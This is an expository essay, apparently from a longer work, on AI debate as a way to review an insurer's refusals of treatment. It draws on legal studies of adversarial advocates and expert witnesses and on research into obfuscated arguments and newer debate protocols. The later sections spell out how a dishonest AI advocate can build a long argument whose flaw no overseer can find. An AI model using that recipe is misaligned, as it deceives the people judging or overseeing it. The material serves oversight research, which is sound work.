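In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested another possible advantage of opposing advocates, that they protect a judge from her own prejudice. In Damaska's account of the experiment, college students judged whether a man in a tavern fight had acted in lawful self-defence, based on fifty short factual statements, half of them favourable to him. The researchers led half of the students to expect that he was guilty. In the adversarial version, two people each read out one side's twenty-five statements. In the other version, one person read out all fifty,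 still grouped by side. The students who had not been led to expect guilt decided much the same way in both versions. Among those who had, significantly more found him guilty when one person read everything.

Damaska objects that these students never had to work out what happened, because they could take every statement as true. He thinks the experiment tested closing arguments more than the presentation of evidence. That makes the experiment less relevant to trials but more relevant to AI advocates, who will mostly argue about what an agreed set of records means. His other objection, which applies to both, is that nobody had established whether the man was guilty under the rule, so the prejudiced students may have been right. Using two advocates might have reduced wrongful convictions while increasing wrongful acquittals, and the experiment can't show which change was larger.

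A year later, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. Each student could buy facts in five rounds, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

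Partisan lawyers didn't generally search harder than neutral ones. They bought more facts only when the evidence was going against them, about 26 on average compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers in the same position. Two partisans together didn't show the judge more facts than two neutral lawyers did, and every combination of lawyers presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average.

Partisan lawyers changed the balance of the evidence. When the facts were evenly split, two partisans presented them about evenly. When the split was 25–75, they presented about 36–64, because the side with fewer facts in its favor had searched harder and each side left out almost everything unhelpful to it. Two neutral lawyers passed on a 25–75 split unchanged. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the partisan's side gained about ten percentage points whatever the original split.

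Lind and colleagues see some value in helping the losing side. The first facts a lawyer finds may be unrepresentative by chance, and further searching by the side they hurt tends to correct this. But if the first facts were representative, the extra searching makes the judge think the case is closer than it is. AI advocates who have already read the whole file aren't working from a chance sample, so there is much less to correct. Rules that give both advocates the same number of words would also make the two sides look more equal. If most refusals are right, this will usually help challengers who should lose, and lead to wrongful reversals.

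An insurer would also make a mistake by having the deciding system explain its decision neutrally while only the challenger argues as a partisan. In the experiment, that combination favoured the partisan every time.

### What carries over to AI advocates

Courts use rules as well as competition to keep people honest. Parties often have to hand over relevant documents, including ones that hurt their case. Witnesses who lie can go to prison, and lawyers who invent evidence can lose their licence. These rules make it more realistic to assume, as Milgrom and Roberts do, that parties can withhold evidence but not forge it.

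An AI appeal can meet that assumption in other ways, because both advocates have the whole file and the adjudicator can check the pages they cite. For anything written in the file, this may work better than disclosure does in many courts, as long as the advocates have room to raise every page that matters.

The insurer can also make the advocates more equal than lawyers usually are by giving both sides copies of the same model and the same computing power. This could avoid most of the inequality in spending that Demougin and Deffains (2008) describe in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*. They find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than inquisitorial procedure, but think inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable because the state then controls spending on investigation, whereas adversaries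 can spend only what they have.

It is harder to find a substitute for the threat of prison, because training can penalize only the lies that judges catch. It is also unclear how far to trust an advocate's own opinion of its case. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome were substantially biased towards that side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing such a role also distorts how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe about the case.

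If AI advocates share a bias, the adjudicator can't learn much from their stated confidence. An insurer could check this on old cases by assigning the same model to each side in turn and comparing its predictions.

The larger difference is that the advocates will often disagree about inferences instead of documents. Suppose the defender combines forty entries in the file with the results of six published studies and concludes that the treatment won't work. The conclusion may be wrong even if every citation is accurate. If the challenger points to no mistake, it may have missed one, so the adjudicator can't treat its silence as an admission that the argument is sound. She is in the same position as the judge who doesn't know whether the company ever had an inspection, and she will give a bad argument some of the credit that a good one deserves.

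*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies advice that the listener can't verify at all. The experts know everything relevant, but each wants to push the decision in some direction. A single expert withholds a lot of information. Adding a second always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if they have the same bias. If experts with opposite biases can also rebut each other, it is possible for them to reveal everything. This supports having a defender and a challenger even when the person deciding has no source to check.

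The listener in this model knows each expert's bias and can work out exactly what each piece of advice implies. The insurer's adjudicator knows which side each advocate is on, but she may not understand the medical argument well enough to work out what it implies.

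## How non-experts choose between rival experts

Juries face the adjudicator's problem whenever the two sides in a trial bring their own expert witnesses. Unlike ordinary witnesses, who may report only what they observed, experts may also give opinions, and a lawyer who dislikes one expert's opinion can look for another expert. According to *Trials & tribulations*, the US Supreme Court complained in 1858 that litigants could get opposite opinions from professed experts "in any amount".

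In 1901, Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a judge, questioned whether juries could settle disagreements between experts. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, quotes Hand asking how jurors can choose between two statements based on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Experts are called only because jurors can't judge such matters, yet when the experts disagree, the jurors have to judge them anyway. Hand concluded that only people with the specialists' own training could do this competently.

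### Evidence about the experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) accepts that a layperson usually can't settle the disputed question herself, but argues that she may still find evidence about which expert is more likely to be right. He lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their past records. Most of these are little help to the insurer's adjudicator in choosing between two advocates built from the same model.

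Credentials don't help a non-expert choose between the two advocates, because both have the same training and test scores. High scores only give her a reason to expect competent arguments from both sides.

She could ask more copies of the model to read the file and count their opinions, but Goldman uses probability to show why this might add nothing. How far an opinion should move her depends on how likely the expert is to hold it if it is true, divided by how likely he is to hold it if it is false. Suppose a model calls a refusal correct in 90% of the cases where it was correct and in 30% of the cases where it was wrong. The ratio is 3, so if she started at even odds, she should now be 75% sure that the refusal was correct. If a second model says the same, she multiplies by a second ratio:

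chance that the second agrees with the first if the refusal was correct ÷ chance that it agrees if the refusal was wrong

If the second model is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first model's, this ratio is also 3. The total is then 9, and she should be 90% sure. An exact copy agrees whether the first was right or wrong, so its ratio is 1 and she should stay at 75%. If the copy's answers are somewhat random, its agreement adds evidence only if it agrees more often when the first answer was right. If it agrees 80% of the time either way, the ratio is still 1. If it agrees 95% of the time when the first answer was right and 70% when it was wrong, the total ratio is about 4.1, and she should be 80% sure.

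Models from different companies would probably be more independent than copies of one model, but not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text. Goldman notes that human experts in one field often share an influence too, even if they have never influenced each other.

Knowing the experts' interests helps a non-expert choose between them when only one has a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Working for one side can also shift an expert's views, as it did for Spamann's law students. In an experiment that Saks describes, researchers paid 108 experts to review the same case files and randomly assigned each to one side. The experts' views tilted towards their assigned side without any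 prompting.

Both advocates in the appeal are assigned a side, so the adjudicator can't choose between them by comparing their interests. She can still learn from an admission. If a defender arguing to win concedes that the patient took half the usual dose, she has more reason to believe this than anything the defender says in its own favour.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can't predict an eclipse decades ahead, but on the day they can see whether the astronomer was right. Jurors can't research the records of the witnesses they hear, whereas an insurer could run its advocates on thousands of old files. Two copies of a model share the same general record, so the useful figures would be broken down by role and kind of argument. For example, the insurer could count how often a refusal turned out to be wrong when the challenger's main objection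 was about a dose.

This requires cases in which somebody learned the right answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Since nobody learns what a refused treatment would have done, the insurer could instead take the files of patients who did receive the treatment, remove everything dated after the request, and have the advocates argue about an imaginary refusal. But these patients may differ from the ones the system refuses, because somebody thought they were worth treating.

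### What a layperson can learn from the argument

The adjudicator has to rely mainly on the advocates' arguments. Goldman describes two ways an argument can give a layperson a reason to believe its conclusion. In the direct way, she accepts the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. This is difficult because many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, which means a layperson can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Debate is meant to replace esoteric questions with ones the adjudicator can answer, such as whether a blood test result is above a printed limit. She may still not know how much that result matters to the refusal.

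A layperson can judge the experts indirectly by watching how they argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to everything the other says, and the other never rebuts him. The layperson can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but Goldman thinks she can reasonably take the difference as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman treats quick and smooth answers as a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

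Levy doubts that even the stronger sign is much use in the disputes where laypeople most need help. Someone who defends a false position can prepare a plausible reply to every point, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. He has similar doubts about Goldman's other kinds of evidence. For example, only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell whether its members agree because of the evidence or because they defer to one another too much. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when a scientist passes judgement on somebody else's field, and Levy thinks a layperson who rules on such matters is at least as unreliable.

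Levy's point about debating skill applies less when the advocates are two copies of one model, because neither copy is the better debater. If one leaves an important objection unanswered, its side probably had no good answer. Both copies also know the same things, so the adjudicator doesn't need Goldman's step of inferring how much an expert knows from how well they argue, and can instead infer something about the case itself.

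An adjudicator can't reliably infer which side is right from how well each advocate argues if one side is easier to argue regardless of the truth. For example, an advocate defending a refusal of treatment can nearly always say that the treatment carries risks. The inference also fails if the advocate for the wrong side always has a plausible reply, because the adjudicator then sees no difference between the two performances.

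Levy grants that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the person choosing can rely on whatever the experts agree about. The debate rules rely on roughly the same idea when they require an advocate to concede or contest an objection.

### Is a lay choice between experts arbitrary?

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the legal scholar Brewer imagines twelve non-mathematicians hearing from mathematicians on both sides and then deciding whether Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He expects readers to doubt this procedure, then argues that courts use one disturbingly close to it.

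Brewer argues that a person has to understand the aims and methods of science to choose between scientific experts without being arbitrary. Lay judges and juries lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He concludes that their choice is "epistemically arbitrary", roughly meaning that they lack good grounds for thinking the expert they chose is right. As a result, verdicts that depend heavily on such a choice are often legally unjustified too. He calls the requirement that legal decisions not be arbitrary in this way "intellectual due process".

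Brewer's list helps an adjudicator even less when the two advocates are copies of the same model, because only their demeanour can differ. Goldman reports Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Training advocates on laypeople's verdicts would also make demeanour less trustworthy, because it rewards whatever manner wins.

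Goldman answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that a layperson can have grounds, such as an expert's past record, for thinking the expert has good reasons, without knowing what those reasons are. But he calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and Levy thinks people mostly use such evidence to extend trust they already have. For example, an insurer's tests of its advocates will mainly impress patients who already trust the insurer, since other patients will ask who designed the tests.

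The insurer could also test the whole procedure on appeals with known answers. If adjudicators ruled correctly in 85 of 100 such appeals, half of which involved wrong refusals, the insurer would have a reason to trust the next ruling, even if the adjudicator couldn't fully explain why the winning argument was sound. This answers much of Brewer's objection if the test cases resemble the real ones, but it may not satisfy a patient who wants her own ruling to rest on good reasons. Experiments with AI debaters could test whether adjudicators can be this accurate.

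Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* proposes that a jury decide whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it actually does. The parties could still call their own experts. This rule would work fairly well for the insurer's adjudicator on the claim that patients with a certain history rarely respond to the new treatment, because medical researchers may have a settled view about it. It would not help the adjudicator decide whether this patient took her earlier drug properly, because researchers have no view on that.

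Somebody also has to decide which experts belong to the relevant community. Saks describes how American courts handled voiceprints, a technique for identifying a speaker from a recording, when the legal test was whether experts generally accepted it. Judges always admitted the evidence when they consulted only practising voiceprint examiners, and always excluded it when they also listened to acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians. A whole field can also be sincerely wrong. Arson investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen signs of a deliberately set fire, until tests showed that the signs couldn't distinguish such fires from accidental ones. Two AI advocates that had learned from the same textbooks would probably not have argued about those signs.

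### How mock jurors respond to experts

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that laypeople judge what an expert says when they can follow it. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed participants a videotaped trial in which two scientists gave evidence on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a man's illness. The researchers varied how complex one expert's testimony was and how strong his credentials were. Strong credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, the jurors relied mainly on its content.

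This supports breaking an appeal into short, checkable claims. It also suggests a risk when the disputed point remains complex. The advocates have the same credentials, so the adjudicator may rely on another shortcut, such as which advocate sounds more certain.

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice flaws in the research behind another expert's testimony. They varied the quality of a defence expert's research in a written trial transcript. Some jurors read no reply, while others read a prosecution expert who either gave a standard reply or specifically criticised the defence expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. Jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, whether or not he had addressed the methods.

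Suppose, for illustration, that without an opponent, jurors accept 70% of sound testimony and 60% of unsound testimony. An opponent who makes them more discerning might change these rates to 70% and 40%, while one who only makes them more sceptical might change them to 50% and 40%. Both opponents reduce acceptance of unsound testimony by the same amount, but the second also makes jurors reject more sound testimony, so the gap between the two rates stays at ten points. In an experiment that used only unsound testimony, both opponents would look equally useful.

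A later experiment was more encouraging. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) gave mock jurors two opposing scientific experts, one with a stronger argument than the other. All the jurors heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard one that exposed flaws in the research. Individual jurors who heard about the flaws were more likely to side with the stronger science. So specific criticism can help, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to show when it will. In an AI appeal, the advocate for the wrong side will also offer specific criticisms, which may sound just as convincing.

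### Changing who advises or who judges

Courts and reformers have also tried to reduce how much a jury must work out alone. Hand wanted neutral experts, rather than experts chosen by the parties, to advise the jury on the general principles of their field. Rule 706 lets American federal judges appoint a neutral expert. According to Saks, its drafters thought the mere possibility of such an appointment would have a "sobering effect" on the parties' own witnesses.

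Judges seldom use this power. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from around 1990, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) attributes some of this reluctance to judges overestimating their own abilities and so not noticing that they need advice. An insurer could avoid that problem by giving every adjudicator an adviser. If the adviser were a third copy of the model, it would mostly repeat the errors of the first two. A human doctor would be more independent, but in the example the insurer's doctors are less accurate than the system. The doctor might therefore be more useful for explaining why a disputed point matters than for saying which side should win.

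Australian courts pioneered another method, in which the opposing experts testify together. The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. In court, they can question each other as well as answer the judge's questions. Many judges who have used the method like it, but they rarely find out which expert was right, so their approval is weak evidence that it makes rulings more accurate. The method may also depend on professional pride, which makes experts reluctant to exaggerate in front of a colleague who would notice. Facing an opponent who would notice would deter an AI advocate from exaggerating only if its training penalised exaggeration.

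Replacing the jury with an ordinary judge may not help much. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, warn that both judges and jurors might struggle to understand expert evidence and resolve conflicts between experts. Specialist judges come closer to what Hand thought the task required. The United States, for example, sends most patent appeals to a single court, whose judges hear such disputes constantly. It is hard to measure whether this makes them right more often, and specialists may also share their field's mistakes, as a court of arson investigators would have.

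In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made the proposal most similar to debate, an institution later called the science court. It would settle the factual questions in public controversies, such as those over nuclear power, and leave questions of value to elected politicians. Scientists would argue each side and cross-examine each other before a panel, which would publish its findings. In 1976, an American government task force recommended trying the idea, but no permanent court followed, so there is no record of rulings from which to estimate its accuracy.

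Kantrowitz wanted the panel to be made up of able scientists from neighbouring fields, not laypeople. These scientists could follow a technical argument but had no stake in the dispute. The insurer could similarly use doctors from other specialties as adjudicators. They would understand more of each exchange than a layperson, though the advocates might still make arguments the doctors couldn't follow.

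## Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

The debate rules rely on the opposing advocate to find the mistake in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that the advocate often could not, even when it knew the argument was wrong.

### How the problem came up in physics debates

In the OpenAI debates about physics puzzles such as the melting ice cube, the judges were meant to know little physics, so the researchers accepted only people who got at least one easy physics question wrong. Workers hired online often judged carelessly, so judges also had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly.

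The rules against evasion and ambiguity did not help with a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes argued both sides herself. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one of the pipes had a higher pressure, which should push its water further. Arguing the honest side again, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the step that failed.

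A judge might still have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing and ruled correctly, but she would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to spare her. Barnes and colleagues wanted her to rule on one small claim instead, but the honest side couldn't tell her which claim to look at.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They call an argument obfuscated when it meets these conditions:

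- Its conclusion is false, and both advocates know this.
- Only a few of its steps are wrong, but they are enough to make it invalid.
- It has so many steps that an unguided search will probably miss the wrong ones.
- Neither advocate knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest one can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem, because the dishonest advocate doesn't know where its own argument fails either and can answer every question consistently.

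### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. This 617-digit number is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Suppose the advocates debate whether the number is prime.

The honest advocate can show that the number isn't prime by running a test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the Miller–Rabin test in its version of the example. The test builds on the fact that dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by an odd prime p leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. In the same way, both advocates can be sure that RSA-2048 has factors without knowing what they are.

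The dishonest advocate claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the advocate only has to rule out factors up to there. It picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. One of these claims is false, because the smaller of the two primes must lie on one side of X, but the honest advocate can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number.

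So the honest advocate guesses which half contains the lie. The dishonest advocate splits that half again, and the honest one guesses again. Reaching a single number takes about a thousand halvings, and the chance that every guess was right is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The judge therefore ends up dividing RSA-2048 by a number that isn't a factor, sees that it doesn't divide evenly, and rules for the dishonest advocate. In the game of counting primes, thirty rounds were enough to expose a lie only because the liar's opponent always knew which half contained it.

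The dishonest advocate can also copy its opponent's complaint. It can insist that some step in the proof that the primality test works must be wrong, although it can't say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice. The proof for the test is short enough to check completely, and the honest advocate could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. Its failure to name a factor would then count for little. They worry more about arguments that look more like honest ones, as they thought those about the physics puzzles did.

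### A recipe, applied to the refused treatment

They also describe how to build an obfuscated argument. An advocate starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest advocate would say. The advocate then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each of these claims in the same way.

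In formal logic, an advocate can keep splitting a false statement into more claims indefinitely, with only one of them false. To defend a false statement F, the advocate chooses a statement A with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the mistake is A itself, and if A is true, the mistake is "if A, then F". Each further split doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false.

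Suppose the refusal of treatment is wrong, but the file contains no half dose or other error to show it. Both advocates have learned from thousands of earlier cases that patients with similar files usually respond to the treatment. The defender still has to argue that this patient will not. It claims that the patient's symptoms now come mostly from old damage instead of active disease, and that the treatment doesn't help old damage. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither advocate can identify which.

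The defender supports the claim about old damage by saying that a blood marker of inflammation has been low for a year, and that in patients like this a low marker means the disease is inactive. To support the claim about the treatment, it cites a trial in which people with old damage did not improve, and says those people resembled this patient. After ten rounds of splitting every claim in two, the argument rests on 1,024 small claims. The adjudicator could look up many of them, and nearly all would turn out to be true.

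Each run of the debate follows one path and tests one small claim. If the challenger has to choose its paths at random, and there is one flaw among 1,000 steps, then after twenty runs on different steps:

chance of having found the flaw = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

A 90% chance would take 900 runs, but the adjudicator has only one afternoon. A challenger could use the same method to attack a correct refusal, so obfuscated arguments can cause wrongful reversals as well as missed errors. Which is more likely depends partly on which side loses when nobody finds a flaw.

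### Why honest arguments look the same

Now suppose that the refusal was right and that all 1,000 steps of the defender's argument are sound. The challenger insists there is a mistake but can't find it. The adjudicator checks twenty steps at random, and all of them hold. If one step had been flawed, she would still have missed it 98% of the time. So if she started out thinking the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, she should now be about 50.5% sure that it is sound.

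Asking the advocates how confident they are in each step doesn't help much either, because tiny differences add up over so many steps. If each step in a 1,000-step argument independently has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right, but at 99.9% per step that falls to about 37%. An adjudicator looking at a single step would have to tell 99.99% from 99.9%. Barnes and Christiano met a milder form of this problem in their honest arguments. One argument had about thirty claims when less than half of it was written out, and the widest gap between the two sides on any claim was roughly 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

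Distrusting every argument that is long and conjunctive, meaning that every step has to hold, would lead the adjudicator to distrust many honest arguments along with the obfuscated ones. An expert who solves a physics puzzle quickly relies on shortcuts she has learned to trust. A layperson has no reason to trust them, so in a debate the expert has to justify each shortcut or replace it with the full working, which makes her argument longer. It also doesn't help to ask whether an advocate is giving the reasoning that led it to its answer, because an honest advocate may have to give a different argument for a layperson to understand.

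The defender of a sound argument would be safe if it could convince the adjudicator that the challenger would have found any flaw that existed. But the challenger might miss some flaws. Even if it wouldn't, the defender may know this only from long experience with similar arguments, which it can't share with the adjudicator.

Flaws can also stay hidden when nobody is trying to hide them. In a footnote to their paper on this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper contained an error. They had defined a key condition with the wrong kind of probability. Three of them found and corrected the error.

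### Knowledge that doesn't come as an argument

Barnes and Christiano think people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate tests the steps of an argument, so it works badly for knowledge that comes from data. They suspect that experts are justified in being 90% sure of an answer much more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check and that supports that confidence.

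A doctor who has treated hundreds of similar patients may be right to expect a treatment to work, because her expectations have usually been right before. If the adjudicator asks why, she can name a few features of the case, but those may not be enough to justify her confidence. Her record would justify it, but that record is evidence about her judgment and doesn't explain why this patient should respond.

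Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about slinkies, the toy springs, for a similar reason. Videos showed clearly how the springs behaved, but nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation. They decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when the best reason for an answer was that people had seen it happen. Many answers in medicine rest on observation in this way. Advocates can cite a published trial and argue about how it was done, but they can't do that with a pattern the insurer's system learned from its training data.

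People also use trained intuition to recognise bad arguments. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her if it avoided the simpler approach of using energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable. The adjudicator is in the same position with medicine. A challenger with excellent medical intuition may well detect that the defender's argument is odd, but it has to give the adjudicator reasons, and it may not have any that she can check.

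*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this gap in terms of the length of explanations. Suppose an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a human takes another 1,000, so the full explanation has a million steps. Debate could cut this to 2,000, because the system would write out its own 1,000 steps and then explain only the one its opponent disputes. But suppose neither system can work out the answers to those 1,000 steps. The dishonest one can then fill in answers so that exactly one is wrong, and its opponent would have to ask for all million steps of explanation to be sure of finding the error.

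This led Barnes and Christiano to lower their estimate of what debate can settle. They think that if the advocates are limited to polynomial time, as the judge is, she can no longer rely on the results about PSPACE and NEXP and can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. These are roughly the problems whose answers have a short proof that a judge can verify with the help of random checks. For these problems, both advocates could simply write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judgement check every step.

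### Reasons to think the problem is limited

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are easy to make is thin. Barnes told Filan that her team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some, looked them over, and judged that people could get good at writing them with practice. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The claim about every physics question is therefore the opinion of the people who built the arguments, and other physicists might have found the weak steps quickly.

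The same reader suggested that the honest advocate could start a debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. This might work for RSA-2048, where the honest advocate can explain why factoring is hard. In physics, it may only be able to say that this approach to a problem tends to get messy. That judgment again rests on experience, and a dishonest advocate could make the same complaint about a sound argument.

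Another reader proposed that each side first write out its full argument in lay language, so that its opponent can quote any passage that lacks support. This works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. An insurer could therefore limit the defender to, say, fifty steps and have people check all of them, but it would lose some correct refusals that take more steps to justify.

Barnes later suggested, in a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that such arguments may be possible only in circumstances that people can learn to recognise. The liar has to spread the chance of error over many small claims, which is easy with ranges of numbers but may be hard elsewhere. For example, false claims about what a foreign sentence means would probably soon contradict each other.

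The reply to her comment added that an advocate can often identify when more work could improve its answer. In those cases, one could give its opponent more computing power and see whether the winner changes. This wouldn't help with factoring, where there is almost no partial progress before finding the factor. An insurer could try the test on old files. If extra computing power often changed the result, the insurer would know that the advocates were missing flaws they could have found.

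The risk also depends on the field. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that conclusions in empirical science and law often rest on many separate pieces of evidence, so a few errors make no difference. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this makes lies easier to catch. Suppose an advocate says that 60 of the 90 studies on a question support its claim. If there is really no majority, at most 45 do, so the advocate is wrong about at least 15 of its 60. Checking one of the 60 at random then has at least a 25% chance of finding an error, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. But if the advocate says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error overturns the majority. Ten checks would find that error only 20% of the time, and the opponent has to check all 50 to be sure. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument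 that depends this heavily on single pieces of evidence when assessing each piece takes fuzzy human judgement, and they build that suspicion into their rules for debate.

Formal mathematics avoids the problem in another way, since Lean can check every step. In a dispute about a refused treatment, the claim that patients with a certain history respond to the treatment may rest on many studies, so a few bad ones would not matter. Whether this patient took the earlier drug properly depends on a short chain of facts that the adjudicator can check in full. The defender can most easily make an obfuscated argument when it has to explain, through many small medical judgements, why the studies apply to this patient.

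## Debate rules designed to withstand obfuscated arguments

Theorists want debate rules to be sound, meaning that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim, and complete, meaning that an honest advocate can win with a true one. A rule that rejected every long argument would stop obfuscation and so be sound, but it would be far from complete. Since 2023, researchers have proposed three sets of rules that aim for both, and each works only for arguments of a certain kind.

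### Writing out the whole argument

A flaw is easier to hide in an argument that nobody has written out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore studies problems where the advocates can write out everything. The paper's example is an AI system that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but paying an expert to read every draft would be far too expensive.

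In the insurance case, the defender would write out every step from the file to the refusal. The challenger would read all of them and point to one it predicts a person would reject. The adjudicator would rule on that step alone, and the defender would lose if the step failed.

The number of human rulings stays the same however long the argument is. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest advocate needs on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to human judgements that vary at random and used Lean to check their main theorem for that case.

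Obfuscation fails under these rules because the challenger can check every step, provided it can predict how a person would rule. A computer can easily find one false step among a thousand by reading them all. The false argument about RSA-2048 worked only because its claims could split about a thousand times, producing far too many pieces to write down.

The honest advocate must therefore have reasoning that people could have checked, given enough time. A system that refuses a treatment because of a pattern in thousands of old files has no such reasoning to write out. The reasoning can also be too long. If every claim rests on 99 smaller ones, three levels of splitting produce 970,299 end points, and five levels about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would still need only one human ruling on such a tree of claims, but the advocates would have to work through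 all of it, which is infeasible in most cases.

The theory also gives a reason to have an opponent. In mathematics, a single untrusted adviser can convince a weak judge of very difficult claims through what computer scientists call interactive proofs. These proofs need an exact definition of every step. The main theorems about them fail when the steps depend on a black box, something that can be questioned but not looked inside, and human judgement is a black box in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two advisers compete.

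### Putting odds on each step

When an argument is too long to write out, the challenger may know that something in it is wrong but not what. The prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the challenger win without locating the error. The defender, as the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and the challenger, as the estimator, states how probable it thinks each one is. The defender then picks a sub-claim and argues that the challenger's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim and ends when the adjudicator rules on a claim small enough for her to judge.

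In the earlier example, the defender claims that the patient's symptoms come mostly from old damage and that the treatment doesn't help old damage. Suppose exactly one of these claims is false and neither advocate knows which. Under the older rules, the challenger had to guess. Now it can rate each claim 50% likely to be true. To score, the defender has to say which rating is too low, but it can only guess, so it gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a challenger with about as much computing power as the defender can produce ratings that the defender can't tell from the truth.

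A dishonest challenger can use the same move against an honest defender. Suppose the refusal was right and all 1,000 steps of the argument for it are sound. The challenger rates every step at 99.9%, which implies only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. Each rating is only a tenth of a percentage point too low, so the defender has almost nothing to correct at any one step, even though the resulting estimate is 63 points too low.

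The guarantee for honest defenders applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't change the conclusion. Long chains of steps are unstable, but separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion can make a stable argument. If any two of three independent test results are enough to show that a disease is inactive, and each is 90% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 97% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the small claims that people judge. Someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent, and a lay adjudicator may not notice if all three results came from the same blood sample.

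The scoring also depends on stability. The smaller the errors that could change the conclusion, the faster the rewards must grow from round to round. If an error of a tenth of a point could matter, each round must be worth at least 1,000 times the one before.

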